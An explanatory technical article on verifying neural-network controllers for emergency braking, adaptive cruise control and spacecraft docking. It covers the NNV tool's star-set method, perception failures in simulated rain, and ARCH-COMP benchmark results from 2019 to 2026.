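In the verified model, the controller receives the true distance and speed. A real car has to estimate the distance from sensors. Tran, Xiang and Johnson wrote in their 2020 survey that verification methods could not yet handle systems with perception components because of their size.

Cai and Koutsoukos, two of the 2019 team, soon showed how much this leaves out. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), they studied a very similar braking system in CARLA. They also trained a controller by DDPG for 1,000 episodes, with the same range of starting speeds and about the same starting distance. In this system, though, a second neural network estimated the distance from camera images. They trained that network on 8,160 images with little or no rain. Its average error on test images was 0.56 metres,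 and in one ordinary run the car stopped 1.98 metres from the obstacle.

They then made the rain heavier during the approach. In one run, the rain exceeded the training range after 2 seconds, the error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the obstacle. Rain in this simulator affects only the image, not the brakes or the road. The equations of motion were therefore as accurate as before, and a proof based on them and on true distances would have remained valid even though the car crashed.

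A verifier could allow for small sensor errors by letting the measured distance vary within a range around the true distance, which adds another weight to the star at each step. But this requires a maximum error, and 0.56 metres is only an average. Cai and Koutsoukos instead built a detector that runs in the car and raises an alarm when the images stop resembling the training data. In 200 simulated runs, it detected all 92 cases of unfamiliar rain and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108 runs, depending on the settings. The alarm came within about a second of the rain leaving the training range. At 25 metres per second, the car travels up to about 25 metres in that time, so any backup braking would need that much extra distance.

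Later work has begun to include the camera in the proof. Akinwande and colleagues ran their 2026 tool on an emergency braking system in which a network trained to generate images stands in for the camera. The network generates an image from the true distance and four small random inputs that change at every step, and the controller brakes based on that image. The specification is stricter than the 2019 rule because the car must stop before it reaches the obstacle. Such a proof covers only the images that the network can produce within those limits on its inputs, so it would cover heavy rain only if the network could generate images of it.

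## What did the cruise control tests show, and what became of the method in NNV?

The braking model is linear, but Tran and colleagues also tried their method on a nonlinear plant, an adaptive cruise control (ACC) system. ACC holds the driver's chosen speed when the road is clear and otherwise keeps a safe gap to the car ahead.

This test did not use reinforcement learning, despite the paper's title. The team trained its networks to replace a model predictive controller, a conventional design that repeatedly predicts the car's motion over a short period and uses optimization to choose the best command. The paper's only evidence about controllers trained by reinforcement learning therefore comes from the braking system.

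### The 2019 test

The plant has six state variables: the position x, speed v and acceleration γ of each car. Each car follows the equations

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = γ and dγ/dt = −2γ + 2a − μv²,

where a is the commanded acceleration and μ = 0.0001 is a friction parameter. The actual acceleration follows the command with a lag of about half a second. Because the μv² term makes the plant nonlinear, the team used CORA for the physical part of the calculation.

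The following car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the lead car at 32 to 32.2. The lead driver then brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, or 50 control periods, the gap must be at least 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the following car's speed. At 30 metres per second, the required gap is 52 metres, so the following car can break this rule without coming close to a crash.

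The following car starts 10 to 11 metres along the road, and the lead car starts 90 to 110 metres along it. Tran and colleagues divided the lead car's starting range into ten 2-metre slices and checked four networks with 20 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Slices certified | Lead positions certified (m) | Time per slice (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 92–110 | 210–265 |
| 5 | 10 | 90–110 | 289–360 |
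| 7 | 7 | 96–110 | 393–598 |
| 10 | 5 | 100–110 | 1,762–3,852 |

Tran and colleagues call the five-layer network "the safest controller" and say the larger ones are not necessarily good candidates for keeping the system safe. The results don't support a ranking by safety, because the verdict in the other nine cases was "uncertain", not "unsafe". In random simulations, the team found violations by all four networks when the lead car started between 65 and 70 metres, but none when it started between 70 and 110 metres.

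The equations also suggest that real failures in the tested range are unlikely. If the following car held 30.2 metres per second for the full five seconds, regardless of what the lead car did, the gap from the closest start would shrink from 79 metres to about 67, still well above the required 52.3. To break the rule, a controller would have to speed the car up considerably while the lead car was braking. The nine uncertain verdicts are more likely due to loose reachable sets.

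The star algorithm analyses each network exactly, so network size does not add error directly. But if CORA's calculation loses some of the dependence of the command on the state, a network whose command varies more across a set of states will give a looser result. Deeper networks may well vary more in this way, but the team tested only one network of each size, so the differences could also come from chance variation in training. The trend isn't consistent either, since the three-layer network did slightly worse than the five-layer one.

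### How did it compare with other methods in 2019?

Tran and colleagues set their running times beside published times for three rival methods:

- Verisig, which converts a network with smooth neurons into a system of differential equations, took an average of 1,690 seconds to check a quadrotor over 30 steps. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller has 40 neurons.
- A method based on a logic solver, called SMC, verified only three of 17 controllers, with 22, 32 and 82 neurons. When a system had no counterexample to find, it usually reached its one-hour time limit.
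- Sherlock, which approximates the network with polynomials, handled a controller with 500 neurons over 50 steps in 1,081 seconds.

They report that their method took an average of 275.68 seconds per slice for the 100-neuron cruise controller over 50 steps, but the ten times in their results average about 305 seconds. They suggest that stars may be faster than Verisig and SMC, but describe Sherlock as probably the fastest and most scalable.

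These figures can't establish a ranking because they come from different plants, computers and types of neuron. Verisig works with sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent neurons, which the 2019 star method could not handle. A fair comparison requires every tool to solve the same problem on the same machine, which the yearly competition later arranged.

### From algorithm to tool

The team had implemented its method in NNV from the start. In 2020, Tran and colleagues described the whole tool at the Computer Aided Verification conference. Its two main uses are checking closed-loop control systems and checking neural networks on their own.

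NNV has two main modules. The computation engine builds the network and the plant from their description files, connects them and computes the reachable sets. The analyser then plots those sets, checks them against the safety rule and, if necessary, looks for counterexamples.

That last function provides the "unsafe" verdict missing from the 2019 checking algorithm. With exact sets, NNV can return "unsafe" directly. If over-approximate sets overlap the unsafe states, NNV runs 1,000 simulations from random starting states. If any of them breaks the rule, the verdict is "unsafe"; otherwise it is "unknown". If one in a thousand starting states leads to a violation, the simulations have a 37 per cent chance of finding none.

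### A harder test in 2020

The tool paper includes a second cruise control test, which uses a network with five layers of 20 neurons. The lead car brakes much harder than before, with a commanded acceleration of −5 metres per second squared, and the cars start only 59 to 62 metres apart. The following car starts at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, so the rule requires an initial gap of up to 52.7 metres.

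In this test the following car has to brake. According to the equations, if the lead car starts at 27 metres per second and the other values are at their worst, a steady command of about −3.8 metres per second squared is needed to keep to the rule for five seconds. If the lead car starts at 24 metres per second, the command has to be about −4.7.

Tran and colleagues checked the network with two versions of the plant. The first has no friction and moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, which makes it linear and discrete. The second is the continuous, nonlinear plant from 2019. They used the over-approximate method for both.

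| Lead car's starting speed (m/s) | Linear plant | Time (seconds) | Nonlinear plant | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | safe | 9.60 | unsafe | 346.62 |
| 28–29 | safe | 9.45 | unsafe | 277.50 |
| 27–28 | safe | 9.82 | unsafe | 289.70 |
| 26–27 | unsafe | 17.80 | unsafe | 315.60 |
| 25–26 | unsafe | 19.24 | unsafe | 305.56 |
| 24–25 | unsafe | 18.12 | unsafe | 372.00 |

The linear results fit the braking calculation, since the network fails when the lead car starts slowly and the following car has to brake hardest. The nonlinear results surprised the team, who explain that they had trained the network on the linear model and that adding a small friction term made it much less safe. They conclude that controllers trained in simulation may fail on real systems because the simulated plant never matches the real one exactly.

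### Can friction explain the result?

Friction seems too weak to account for these verdicts, though the lesson is reasonable. At 30 metres per second, friction changes a car's acceleration by μv²/2, or 0.045 metres per second squared, which shifts the car by at most 0.6 metres over five seconds. The lead car's starting speed differs by 1 metre per second from one row of the table to the next, which shifts its position by 5 metres over the same period. The linear plant passed with the lead car at 27 metres per second, so it probably had more than 0.6 metres to spare with the lead car at 29.

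Friction should help slightly if the controller's commands stay the same. The following car is faster for almost the whole run, so friction slows it more than the lead car, which widens the gap between them and reduces the gap that the rule requires. Friction could do harm only if tiny changes in the controller's inputs made it brake much less. The 2019 test showed no sign of such sensitivity. It used the same friction parameter and a network of the same size, and the verifier certified all ten slices, although the demands on the controller were much lighter.

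The two plant models also represent time differently. The team converted the continuous linear equations into steps by assuming that each command stays constant for 0.1 seconds. This conversion gives a linear plant's exact state at every step, so it should matter little, although only a continuous model can reveal a violation between steps. Loose reachable sets cannot explain an "unsafe" result for the nonlinear plant, because NNV returns that result only after a simulation has broken the rule.

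This leaves the result unexplained. The two set-ups may differ in some unreported way. Running the continuous plant with μ set to zero would show whether friction matters, but Tran and colleagues report no such run.

### NNV since 2020

Most later work on NNV has been on other kinds of network. Version 2.0 added support for recurrent networks, networks that label every pixel of an image, and neural ODEs, in which a network defines a differential equation. For control problems, it added support for plants that switch between several sets of equations.

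*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) describes the latest version of NNV. It still supports neural network control systems and uses the star as its basic set, but a star's centre and basis vectors can now be videos or medical scans. Related versions of the star represent networks that process graphs, such as models of a power grid, and networks whose connection weights are uncertain.

The last of these could be useful for controllers, because engineers often round a network's weights so that it fits on a small computer. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They let the weights in one layer vary by 0.2 per cent of that layer's range and proved that the network's answer would stay correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 using an earlier method.

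NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode for networks too large for a full proof. It runs the network on sampled inputs and computes a set that should contain the output for a chosen share of new inputs from the same distribution, such as 99.9 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Unlike the 2019 guarantee, this one allows rare failures.

None of the experiments in the NNV3 paper involves a plant. The new version cannot yet handle attention, the mechanism that today's large language models depend on, but work on it has begun. The team is also developing a Python version because requiring MATLAB limits who can use the tool.

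### The cruise control benchmark

The cruise control problem from the 2019 paper is still used to test other tools. It is one of the 12 problems in the neural network category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition. The braking system was not included in the 2022, 2023 or 2026 editions. Sasaki and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for the equations and use the same starting ranges, with a controller of five layers of 20 neurons. The tools must now prove the rule for the lead car's whole 20-metre range.

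When the competition began in 2019, the three participating tools verified an average of fewer than two of the five problems, according to *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023). The tools have improved quickly since then, including NNV. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) lists NNV's time for the cruise control problem as 18.6 seconds. Tran and colleagues had needed about 3,050 seconds in total for the ten slices with their five-layer network. The computers were different, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a 160-fold improvement. NNV's developers had meanwhile reduced the error in the plant's reachable sets and added faster, less precise ways to analyse the controller.

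Other tools were faster still. In 2022, CORA took 2.6 seconds and POLAR took 1.9, but each team used its own machine. In 2023 the organizers ran every tool on the same server for the first time. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report 24.98 seconds for NNV, 5.70 for CORA and 0.47 for JuliaReach. NNV failed to verify four of the ten problems that year: a small wheeled vehicle, a quadrotor, the attitude of a rigid body and a spacecraft docking. CORA failed only on the docking problem.

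NNV was still one of five participating tools when Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) noted in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that it had become slightly faster on some problems. It did not take part in 2026, although Vanderbilt researchers, including Johnson, led that year's report. Sasaki and colleagues give no reason for its absence.

All four tools in the 2026 competition verified the cruise control problem. JuliaReach took 0.5 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network's output and combines them symbolically with polynomial descriptions of the plant's motion. This keeps commands connected to the states that produced them, as shared weights do in a star, and it works for nonlinear plants.

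The fourth tool, immrax, took only 0.12 seconds, but it solved a different problem, in which the controller updates its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. This difference can change the result. On a pendulum problem in the same competition, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools proved that the original system, with periodic updates, meets the specification.

### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

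Sasaki and colleagues identify reinforcement learning as the training method in two of the 12 problems. One is the docking problem, in which a spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed within a limit that becomes stricter as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and metres per second. The rule must hold for 40 seconds. The controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the plant is linear.

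No tool has verified the whole problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, the only nonlinear one in the competition, but the size of the starting set also matters. The set includes a spacecraft 99 metres away and moving at 0.396 metres per second, where the speed limit is 0.403. That margin is less than 2 per cent, so even a small over-approximation can make the proof fail.

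JuliaReach can prove the same nonlinear rule if the range of starting velocities is halved in each direction, which leaves a quarter of the original set. In 2023 it could do so only for a set with positions varying by 2 metres and velocities by 0.02 metres per second. The set it can now handle is more than 60,000 times larger by volume. CORA's problem is that its reachable sets grow uncontrollably before the 40 seconds are over.

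In the other problem, a robot must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The organizers provide two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning. For the other, the developers represented each uncertain state as a set and adjusted the network's weights using the whole set instead of a single point.

The robust controller was much easier to verify than the standard one. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds and 22 seconds, after dividing the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach verified the robust controller in 7.6 seconds but could not verify the standard one. Since the two networks have the same architecture and task, the difference must come from their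 training. Developers can therefore make a controller easier to verify by changing how they train it.
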